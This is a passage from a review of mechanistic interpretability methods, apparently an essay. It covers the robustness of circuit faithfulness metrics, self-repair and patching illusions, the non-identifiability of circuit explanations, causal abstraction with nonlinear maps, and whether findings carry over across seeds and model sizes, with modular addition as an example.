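In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the same circuit's faithfulness with small changes to the method. The original description specifies connections between heads, but the 87% came from ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they ablated at every token position, or used activations from individual prompts instead of averages.

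The score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%, but averaging the two percentages (75% and 200%) gives 138%. The original study used the first method, and the second gave much higher scores on the real data. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit may therefore match the model on average partly because large errors in opposite directions cancel.

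*Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes a circuit with a faithfulness of 3.48, or 348%, meaning that its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. Such a circuit probably leaves out parts of the model that normally reduce this difference, and a score above 100% isn't a sign that the circuit is especially good.

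Some of this variation arises because different ablations test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. One connection in it carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Setting that connection to zero destroys this information and breaks the computation, so the connection seems to belong to the circuit. Patching it from another input changes nothing, so it seems not to belong. Both results are correct, because only the first ablation removes the positions. Likewise, the averages in the indirect-object study preserve the information that a name comes next. The 87% therefore measures how well the circuit chooses between names, not how the model knows that a name is needed.

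### Formal tests

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Their three strictest tests are:

- Equivalence. The circuit and the model should each score higher on about half the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points.
- Independence. With the circuit removed, the remaining network's scores should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
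- Minimality. Removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed pieces of those.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits in compiled networks | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
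| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Greater-than (completing a date range with a later year) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only two circuits from trained networks passed any of the three tests. Both came from toy transformers, and neither passed all three. The indirect-object circuit's failure on equivalence is unsurprising, because it was already known to fall 13% short of the model. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the test detected no problem, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often their tests miss real problems.

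They also compared the published circuits with random subnetworks, and the circuits did much better on this test. The indirect-object circuit was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks containing 90% of the model's connections. But about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed without reducing faithfulness much.

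Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. For both these circuits, patching every connection in the model did less damage than patching the circuit alone, which shouldn't happen if damage measures importance. It didn't happen with zero ablation. Shi and colleagues conclude that this damage isn't enough evidence to judge a circuit, especially when researchers use patching.

### When other parts compensate

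Wang and colleagues expected the logit difference to fall sharply when they ablated all three name movers at once, because these heads write the answer. It fell by only 5%. Other heads had taken over, and the researchers added eight of them to the circuit as "backup name movers". They suspect that this backup behavior comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

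Some compensation happens without backup parts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces part of it to layer normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard size before the model computes its output. Suppose the other heads contribute 3 units towards the right answer and the whole activation has size 10. After rescaling to size 1, their contribution is 0.30. If ablating a head shrinks the activation to size 9, the same 3 units become 0.33, which makes up for some of what the head contributed. Rushing and Nanda confirmed this in a small Pythia model by ablating a head in the last layer, where rescaling was the only possible source of repair. The amount of repair is noisy, which makes it hard to correct for.

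A small effect from ablating a part is therefore poor evidence that the network doesn't use it. Path patching had already shown that the name movers strongly affect the output, so the 5% drop mostly shows how well the rest of the model compensates for their removal. It would be a mistake to conclude from the drop that these heads don't matter, or to rely on removing them to stop the behaviour.

### Patching a dormant pathway

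Patching along a single direction can cause the opposite mistake, making a network seem to use something it normally doesn't. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes three activations h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which equals x. Here x reaches the output through h₃. h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output, while h₂ could affect the output but is always zero.

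When the network runs with x = 1, h = (1, 0, 1). We then patch along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, taking the value from a run with x = 5. The two runs differ along this direction only because h₁ differs, but the patch changes h₁ and h₂ equally, giving h = (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. Patching h₃, which carries the signal, would give the same output, but this patch works by using variation in the disconnected h₁ to activate the dormant h₂.

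Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. They looked for the signal that indicates whether the name movers should avoid the first or the second name. They used distributed alignment search, which optimises a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. One place they searched was a layer of neurons between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers, where the original study had found no significant contribution. They measured the percentage of the logit difference that each patch removed. A value over 100% meant that the wrong name had the higher logit on average.

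Patching along the optimised direction removed 46.7% of the logit difference. Patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, increased the difference by 8%, slightly helping the model. At least three-quarters of the layer's dimensions, like h₁ in the example, have no effect on its output. When the researchers dropped the part of their direction that lay in those dimensions, patching along it removed only 13.5% of the logit difference.

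Makelov and colleagues also optimised a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching along it removed 140.7%, or 127.5% after the same correction, so the effect seems genuine. The warning applies to any direction optimised for its effect, including the one that reversed 53.5% of verdicts in the sentiment study by Tigges and colleagues. But Makelov and colleagues think directions in the residual stream are less prone to the problem.

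Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of distributed alignment search, responded in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They object to the word "illusion" and consider such directions a real part of how a network represents information.

First, the test can reject a direction that everyone agrees is right. In the toy network, the direction (0, 0, 1) picks out h₃. It is the sum of (0, −0.4, 0.8), which cannot affect the output, and (0, 0.4, 0.2), which can. Patching from x = 1 to x = 5 with the second part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ would count as an illusion under this test.

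This depends on leaving the second part at its reduced length. If the second part is rescaled to length one, as in the code that Makelov and colleagues used, it gives an output of 5 and h₃ passes. The misleading direction then passes too, because its second part becomes identical to that of h₃. The objection therefore holds in the toy network, where the test cannot separate good directions from bad ones at either length. We can conclude less from it about GPT-2, whose layers have hundreds of outputs instead of one.

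Second, Wu and colleagues argue that the direction in the neuron layer hardly works. Patching along it made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they regard as a failure to find anything. But a patch can halve a small logit difference without changing which name ranks first. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection. They argue that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, and that three contributions of this size would be enough to reverse the answer.

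Wu and colleagues also criticise an experiment on factual recall in which the researchers optimised each direction on a single pair of facts. A direction fitted to one pair may simply force one answer, so Wu and colleagues recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones.

Both sides agree on where the signal is. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, patching succeeded about 70% of the time in the residual stream after the same layer and about 4% of the time in the neuron layer. They disagree about whether the neuron layer contains an idle direction or two active ones whose effects cancel out, though Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions are mathematically equivalent. Either way, the layer contributes little or nothing on net to this signal in a normal run, so someone who wanted to monitor or edit the signal should look elsewhere. The whole-layer patch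 already suggested this, and it avoids the dispute about how to split a direction.

### From causal relevance to causal role

Even a sound intervention may leave open what a part does. Hu and colleagues propose five principles for getting from experimental results to a mechanism, on the understanding that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it:

1. Treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis.
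2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish causal relevance (changing a part changes the behaviour) from causal role (what the part contributes).
4. Distinguish the roles of separate parts from how those parts depend on one another.
5. Look for what stays the same across conditions, then reconsider whether the original unit was the right one.

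The greater-than task shows why the first principle matters. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues traced the behaviour to neurons in GPT-2 small that favour years later than the one in the prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* analysed the behaviour again, using features from a relative of the SAE. Some of these features favoured late years almost regardless of the prompt, promoting 62 even when the range began at 90. The researchers selected the features using a single prompt, which may explain some of the difference, but the choice of unit also affected what they saw.

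Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song even though the region is not essential to it, which illustrates the third principle. Setting an attention head's activation to zero can mislead in a similar way. Later layers may rely on the head's average activation as a constant, so performance can fall even if the head carries no information about the task.

Hu and colleagues recommend settling what a part does by testing predictions on which rival explanations disagree. Wang and colleagues did this for the heads that respond to repetition. These heads might pass on which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid (the second name in the sentence). Ablation removes both kinds of information, so the researchers instead patched in activations from prompts in which only one of them differed. Patching the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference.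 Changing only the position had at least 88% of that effect, while changing only the name had less than 8%. The heads that respond to repetition therefore pass on a position, which the S-inhibition heads use to steer attention.

An experiment on mice illustrates the fourth principle. Before a planned movement, a region at the front of each brain hemisphere shows preparatory activity. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the time the mouse was due to move. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which experiments on one side alone could not have revealed.

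The indirect-object circuit has this kind of gap. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads but not the layers of neurons between them. When they ablated all of these layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task, although ablating any one of them alone did little harm.

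## What if several explanations fit the same network?

Wang and colleagues described two circuits for the indirect-object task, and both came close to the model's average performance. If two explanations pass the same test, that test doesn't show which one is right.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value. Similarly, an explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence rules out every alternative, except those that differ only in ways researchers have agreed to ignore. Interpretability researchers rarely discuss this condition, but they often assume it holds when they refer to "the circuit" for a task.

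### Every explanation of a tiny network

Before the dead-salmon study, Méloux, Portet and colleagues trained a network small enough that they could check every possible circuit in it (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. They considered only explanations made of logic gates, simple operations such as AND and OR, and searched in two directions.

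The circuit-first search tested every subset of the network's neurons and connections on its own and found 85 circuits that got every answer right. For each circuit, it then tried to assign a logic gate to every neuron so that a threshold on the neuron's activation reproduced the gate's output. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

In the algorithm-first search, the researchers began with two ways to compute XOR: "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They then looked for neurons that could hold each intermediate result and tested every match with interchange interventions, which make the same swap in the algorithm and the network.

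For example, the first algorithm outputs 0 for the inputs (0, 0) and also for (1, 1). If we run it on (0, 0) but take the value of "A or B" from a run on (1, 1), it outputs 1, because "A or B" is now true and "both" is still false. If certain neurons hold the value of "A or B", patching their activations in the same way should make the network output 1. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. The researchers found 159 matches with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

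These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. The circuit count doesn't exclude circuits that only add a harmless connection to a smaller working circuit. Some interpretations also differ only on cases that never arise. In a second XOR network, one neuron received signals from a "not both" neuron and a "neither" neuron. The first can't be 0 while the second is 1, so logic gates that differ only on that combination fit equally well. Forcing that combination with an intervention would distinguish them.

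The researchers also tested 56 formulas for XOR on that network, and four of them matched. Two of the four use the same neurons and differ only in whether a high activation counts as 1 or 0, so they are arguably the same explanation. But the two algorithms that matched the first network differ in substance because they combine different intermediate results.

The number of explanations grew quickly with network size. As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median count rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search, and none had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. Large models learn many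 tasks at once, so they may have fewer alternative explanations for each task than their size suggests.

They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. Any working circuit for the whole network could end with any of these. However, they had narrowed those layers to three neurons to be able to enumerate the circuits, which made this part of the network much like the tiny ones.

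### Alternatives in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but several studies from 2026 suggest that multiple circuits can explain the same behavior even outside toy networks. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined the kind of neuron groups that researchers report as responsible for an answer, in pre-trained models from three families. Testing every subset of a group often revealed alternatives when the model was unsure of its answer, and fewer when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found evidence that circuits aren't unique in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and compared this to degeneracy in biology, where structurally different parts perform the same function.

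*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect alternative circuits. A large network has so many subsets of connections that some subsets with little overlap must add up to nearly the same output. If the model's top answer leads by a clear margin, these small differences in output don't change it. This suggests there might be more alternatives when a model is confident, which is the opposite of the result for neuron groups. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the theorem is about circuits anywhere in the network, while the experiment was confined to groups that researchers had already selected.

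### Matching almost any algorithm to a network

Causal abstraction is the theory behind interchange interventions. In this theory, an algorithm is a correct high-level description of a network if there is a map between their states under which interventions on one have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the other.

The XOR study assigned each intermediate result to its own group of neurons. In language models, researchers usually look for directions instead. They apply a reversible map φ to the activations, replace some of the resulting coordinates with those from another run, and apply φ⁻¹ to get back to ordinary activations. Distributed alignment search, the method in the dispute about idle directions, uses a linear φ that in effect rotates the activations. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be linear.

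*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if φ can be any reversible function, any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that solves it. The theorem also assumes that the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are, and that every layer preserves all the information about the input. Every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

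The proof works roughly as follows:

1. A layer's activations determine the input, so φ can recover the input from them.
2. φ computes the intermediate value that the algorithm needs and puts it in one coordinate. The other coordinates keep the information about the input.
3. A swap produces a combination of coordinates that may never occur in an ordinary run. φ⁻¹ can send this combination to any unused activation from which the remaining layers produce the output the algorithm requires.

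In the XOR example, φ⁻¹ would only have to map the swapped combination to some activation that leads to an output of 1. So φ can carry out the algorithm itself, while the network supplies little more than a record of the input and a way to produce each output.

The experiments went further than the theorem by also matching algorithms to networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters and a simple algorithm for the indirect-object task. The algorithm checks whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and picks the right name. Only the models with at least 160 million parameters had learned the task. With a flexible nonlinear φ, the algorithm could be aligned perfectly with models of every size, even when their weights were random.

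Conclusions about where a network stores something can also depend on the kind of map used to find it. In a small network trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps found the algorithm's intermediate results in the first two layers but did much worse in the third. With nonlinear maps, this difference disappeared.

Training may not find a perfect map even when one exists. One algorithm for the comparison task never scored much above 50%, apparently because the nonlinear map wasn't powerful enough. On the indirect-object task, φ did badly when the researchers trained it on one set of names and tested it on another. Testing on new names is therefore a useful check on a learned map, although the theorem implies that some map would pass.

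Restricting φ to linear maps avoids the triviality, and in the 410-million-parameter model the linear score tracked the model's ability fairly closely during training. But there is good evidence that networks represent some things nonlinearly, such as days of the week, which can lie on a circle. Linear maps may therefore miss real structure, while unrestricted maps can find structure that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. There is no agreed way to decide how much flexibility to allow.

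### A definition and a worked example

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* offers a definition of identifiability that covers both circuits and causal abstraction. An interpretability task has three parts:

- μ, a distribution of questions about the network, such as "What is the output for this input if we set this neuron to zero?"
- E, the class of allowed explanations, such as all circuits or all linear probes.
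- D, a measure of the error between the network's answer to a question and the explanation's answer.

The risk of an explanation e is its expected error over questions q drawn from μ:

L(e) = 𝔼_{q∼μ}[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)]

The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation e in E minimises the risk L(e), treating explanations as the same if they differ only in ways agreed in advance not to matter. For example, interchange intervention accuracy is 1 − L(e) when the questions are random swaps and D is 1 for a wrong output and 0 for a right one. More data improves the estimate of L(e), but it can't help us choose between two explanations whose true risks are equal.

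The paper's example is a network with two redundant paths. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. Either path is enough to make Y equal X. There are four candidate circuits: neither part, A only, B only, and both. In each candidate, any part left out stays at 0, even if someone tries to change it. The table shows how often each candidate gives the wrong output if X is 0 half the time.

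| Question | Network's output | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 1 | Always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Set A to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A and B to 0 | Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without an intervention, three candidates are tied, so this task isn't identifiable. Setting both parts to 0 doesn't distinguish between them. Setting A to 1 rules out "B only", which fails to predict that the output will be 1 when X is 0. Setting A to 0 rules out "A only", which wrongly predicts that the output will always be 0. If μ gives equal weight to the first three questions in the table, the risks are 2/3 for "neither", 1/6 for "A only", 1/6 for "B only", and 0 for "both", so the task is identifiable and the answer is "both".

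The completeness test from the indirect-object study would also select "both". Ablating A and B one at a time would suggest that the network uses neither, because each compensates when the other is removed, much as the backup name movers did.

If some explanation answers every question perfectly, adding questions to μ can only reduce the number that do, and removing questions can only increase it. A researcher therefore can't make such a task identifiable by asking fewer questions. Narrowing E, the set of candidate explanations, can make it identifiable, but only by assumption. If E contained only "neither" and "A only", "A only" would be the one explanation that fit, even without any evidence against B. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers state such restrictions and report every explanation that remains. For the toy network before any intervention, that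 report would be "A, B or both".

### Two sources of ambiguity

Several explanations can fit the same evidence for two reasons. The first is underspecification, where the class of explanations is so flexible that many of its members fit. This mainly affects methods that predict something from inputs or activations, such as probes, saliency maps and SAEs. For example, two probes can be equally accurate on the examples a researcher has but disagree on new ones. Hu and colleagues similarly argue that feature directions are not a unique way to divide up a model's activity.

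In overdetermination, the network itself has several causes, each enough to produce the behaviour on its own, as in the toy network. This mainly affects causal methods such as ablation and circuit discovery.

The main remedy for underspecification is to restrict E, for instance by using simpler probes, while for overdetermination it is to enrich μ with more targeted interventions. The wrong remedy may achieve nothing. For example, limiting the toy task to the smallest circuits that work still leaves "A only" tied with "B only". In a causal-abstraction test, restricting φ can rule out false matches, but adding more swaps can't rule them all out while φ is unrestricted, because the theorem covers all swaps between activations that real inputs can produce.

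We can easily choose targeted interventions in the toy network because we know about both paths. In a large model, a second path may operate only in certain contexts, and researchers don't know in advance which interventions would reveal it. Results can also depend on how they intervene. The 2026 study of neuron groups found that setting neurons to zero and replacing their activations with those from other inputs led to completely conflicting conclusions about the same neurons.

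### Realism

Realists want to find the algorithm that the network actually runs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that networks develop internal structure as they learn to generalise, and that this structure amounts to an implicit explanation of their behaviour. They call the ideal version of this explanation the "ur-explanation" and argue that it is unique. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the right outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the network's activations at each layer.

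By this standard, only "both" describes what the toy network does. "A only" predicts every ordinary output, but it implies that B is always 0, when B actually equals X. "B only" is wrong about A in the same way. A realist can draw this conclusion even if nobody ever intervenes on the network.

Such a verdict is harder to reach about a trained network. In the XOR study, the researchers could see every activation, yet thousands of interpretations were consistent with them. Matching the activations couldn't settle which logical step each one stood for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is compatible with realism, but points out that a realist needs evidence that singles out one algorithm, which is what identifiability requires.

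Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the best explanation depends on what it is for. A safety guarantee may need a much more precise description than a rough attempt to steer the model does. Their realism therefore allows several descriptions of the same algorithm at different levels of detail, but not two incompatible algorithms that are equally correct.

### Pragmatism

Pragmatists accept any explanation that lets people predict and control a network well enough for their purposes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but holds that the choice of μ, E and D objectively determines which explanations do best.

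The explanations "A only", "B only" and "both" are equally good for predicting the toy network's ordinary output. Someone who wants to switch the output off needs "both", because disabling A alone changes nothing. Pragmatists and realists agree on "both" in this case, but pragmatists choose it because it suits the purpose.

This works as long as people use an explanation only for the purpose it was tested for. If a researcher records "A only" because it predicts the output, an engineer might later rely on it to disable the behaviour. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) looks at what happens when an organisation files a circuit as evidence about a model. The study found that its alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so it matters which one the organisation files. A pragmatist should therefore record which questions an explanation has answered correctly, and test it again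 before using it to answer others.

### Explanatory virtues

A third approach is to choose between explanations by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that scientists look for in a good theory. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with two published explanations of how the same model performs an algorithmic task. Both seemed valid, but they propose inconsistent mechanisms. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that explanations with more virtues are more likely to be true, so their approach is a way of pursuing realism when the data leave a choice. Their virtues include:

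- Simplicity. The explanation has few parts, a short description or a short program that generates it. These measures can rank explanations differently.
- Unification. The explanation connects separate observations, so it predicts them better together than one at a time.
- Being hard to vary. No small change to the explanation improves the balance between its accuracy and its complexity. Formally, it is a local maximum of log(accuracy) − complexity, where accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the data.
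- Fruitfulness. The explanation predicts data that nobody used in forming it.

The first three virtues don't identify the right explanation on the toy network's ordinary runs. "A only" and "B only" are simpler than "both", but neither is simpler than the other. Unification doesn't help, because all three explanations already predict every output with certainty, so considering the outputs together can't improve the predictions.

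Preferring explanations that are hard to vary at first counts against the right answer, "both". If complexity is the number of parts, "A only" scores log(1) − 1 = −1 and "both" scores log(1) − 2 = −2, so removing a part from "both" improves its score. Once the data include the results of setting A to 1 and to 0, "A only" and "B only" each give zero probability to an observed result. Their scores fall to minus infinity, which leaves "both" with the highest score.

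Judging explanations by their fruitfulness gives the right answer if the new data include these interventions. This means asking more questions about the network, which was already the remedy for overdetermination. In the XOR study, Méloux and colleagues also found that they couldn't use simplicity to single out one explanation, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to reject an otherwise different account.

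*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* goes further and states that no preference that treats A and B alike can select a single explanation of the toy network. This claim is too strong, because a preference for the largest circuit treats A and B alike and selects "both". The argument does show that no such preference can choose between "A only" and "B only".

Ayonrinde and Jaburi require any valid mechanistic explanation to be causal and testable, so they could reply that virtues such as simplicity are meant to supplement causal evidence. They acknowledge that researchers have not yet agreed on how to measure simplicity. They also rate circuit explanations poorly for unification, because researchers usually study each circuit separately and pay little attention to parts that several tasks share.

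They consider compact proofs the most promising method. It uses an explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for a network, and a better explanation should allow a higher minimum, a shorter proof or both. The method does well on the toy network. A proof that examines only A can guarantee the right output when X is 1 but not when X is 0, because B might still switch the output on, so it guarantees only 50% accuracy. A proof that examines both parts guarantees 100%. However, nobody yet knows how to get useful guarantees this way for much larger models.

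Sometimes no experiment can distinguish between two explanations. Méloux and colleagues give the example of Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe motion in terms of different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. If two explanations of a network made identical predictions for every possible input and intervention, realists could still ask which was true, but nobody would make a worse decision by relying on the false one. Researchers have tested real networks with only a small fraction of the possible interventions, so explanations that fit the results so far equally well may still make conflicting predictions about an untried intervention.

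## Does a finding about one network hold for others?

Most interpretability findings come from a single trained network, often a small one because small networks take less compute to study. People usually want to apply a finding to a different network, such as a larger model, a newer version, or the same model after more training. A finding can hold for one of these and fail for another, so it matters which changes it has already been shown to hold across.

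| What the researcher changes | What a failure suggests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Only the details of the measurement | The result depends on the method | Miller and colleagues remeasured the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small |
| The inputs | The finding holds only for some texts | A sentiment direction from template reviews, tested on real ones |
| The random seed of training | Chance decided it during one run | A second network, trained the same way from other starting values |
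| The size | It depends on how much room the network has | The same task in models with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters |
| The architecture or training data | It depends on the design or the material | A finding from an image model, tested in a language model |

Interpretability researchers can repeat an analysis more easily than most scientists can, because anyone with the parameter file has exactly the same network. Biologists repeating an experiment usually have to use different animals. But a finding that holds up every time researchers repeat the analysis on the same weights can still be an accident of one training run. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes its examples in a random order, so a second run produces a different network even if the researchers change nothing else.

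### Circuits whose parts change

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) tracked circuits for several simple tasks, including the indirect-object and greater-than tasks, through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes acquired each ability, and the types of attention head behind it, after training on similar amounts of text. During training, one head could take over another's role, but the algorithm the heads carried out together stayed the same. The number of parts in a circuit also fluctuated considerably, and larger models tended to have larger circuits.

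Merullo and colleagues (2024) found the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small, where Wang and colleagues had discovered it. The model also used about 78% of the circuit's attention heads for a different task, naming the colour of an object from a list. Hu and colleagues cite both studies to support their view that algorithms tend to stay the same even when the components that carry them out change.

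An engineer can therefore reuse the description of a circuit in a new model, but not the list of heads. With the description, the engineer knows to look for heads that copy names and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but has to find them again, perhaps after every round of training. The evidence that even the description carries over is narrow. All Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so their agreement across sizes can't show that a circuit would survive a change of training data.

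### Features that depend on the seed

Researchers can ask a similar question about a single network by training a second SAE on it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in another. For SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features had a good match. SAEs that penalise activity were more stable than the newer kind that allows a fixed number of active features.

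Song and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in a position paper on feature consistency. With suitable design choices, matched features from different runs reached an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 means identical. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an average can be high even when many features fall short of a strict threshold.

Hu and colleagues report a 2026 result by Gerasimov and colleagues that helps explain the instability. Individual features changed between training runs, but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Suppose some activations vary within a plane. One SAE might describe the plane with arrows pointing east and north, and another with arrows pointing north-east and north-west. The cosine similarity between arrows from different SAEs is never above 0.71, so a matching test would count the SAEs as disagreeing. But both have found the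 same plane, and either pair of arrows can describe any point in it. For example, a point 1 unit east and 3 units north is also 2.8 units north-east and 1.4 units north-west.

Some mismatches may also arise because a network contains far more features than an SAE has room for, so two training runs could each find a different selection of real ones. Whatever the cause, researchers should check a claim about a single numbered feature against a second SAE before building on it. A claim about the subspace is safer. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

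### Modular addition

Modular addition is a good test of whether separately trained networks learn the same algorithm, because researchers can train hundreds of small networks on it and analyse each one thoroughly. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p. On a clock face, p is 12, so 7 + 8 gives 3.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30% of all possible pairs. The network memorised those pairs first and learned to handle the others only much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. The algorithm it ended up with treats numbers as angles. For 7 + 8 on a clock face, it would work like this:

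1. Place each number n at an angle of 30n degrees and represent it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The number 7 is at 210°, which gives (−0.87, −0.50), and 8 is at 240°, which gives (−0.50, −0.87).
2. Add the angles, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y. The cosine of the sum is 0.43 − 0.43 = 0 and the sine is 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These belong to an angle of 90°, the position of 3.
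3. Give each possible answer c a score of cos(90° − 30c°). The correct answer, 3, scores 1. Its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

In general the score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/p and the whole number k is the frequency. The clock-face example uses k = 1. With p = 113 and k = 1 alone, the right answer would score only 0.0015 higher than its neighbours, so the network adds up scores from several frequencies. With k = 5, each step on the clock face covers 150° instead of 30°, and the neighbours 2 and 4 score −0.87. Adding the scores for k = 1 and k = 5 gives the right answer a total of 2, while no other answer gets more than 1. The network with p = 113 used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of their cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in its outputs. Networks trained from other random seeds used different frequencies.

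In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found a second algorithm, which they call the Pizza. They call the procedure above the Clock. The Pizza also places numbers on a circle, but it takes the midpoint between the two numbers instead of adding their angles. For 7 and 8, the midpoint lies at 225°. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 45°, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut through a pizza, and the network determines the answer from which line the midpoint is on.

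The two algorithms predict different scores for an answer c. The Pizza's score is |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)), where the first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. The Clock's score doesn't have this factor. For 7 and 8, the factor is 0.97, so the score is barely reduced. For 1 and 7, which lie opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre of the circle and the factor is 0, so this frequency contributes nothing and the network has to rely on other frequencies.

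Zhong and colleagues found that the architecture influenced which algorithm a network learned. The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from a and b, and attention can do that. When they fixed the attention so that it always weighted both inputs equally, the network could only average them at that stage, and it learned the Pizza. Small changes in settings could change which of the two algorithms a network learned, and some networks ran several procedures in parallel. So a full and correct account of one network was wrong about another that had learned the same task from the same data.

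McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two algorithms are really one. They liken the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 3 is the only number on a clock face that is divisible by 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. This split isn't possible for 113, which is prime, but each frequency still rules out many answers, and a few together leave only one. The researchers found this pattern in transformers and in simpler networks, including ones with several layers.

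*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) challenges the original observation more directly. The researchers compared hundreds of circuits and concluded that networks with fixed attention form representations equivalent to those in networks with ordinary attention. If they are right, the difference that Zhong and colleagues attributed to architecture doesn't exist, at least in networks trained in the usual ways.

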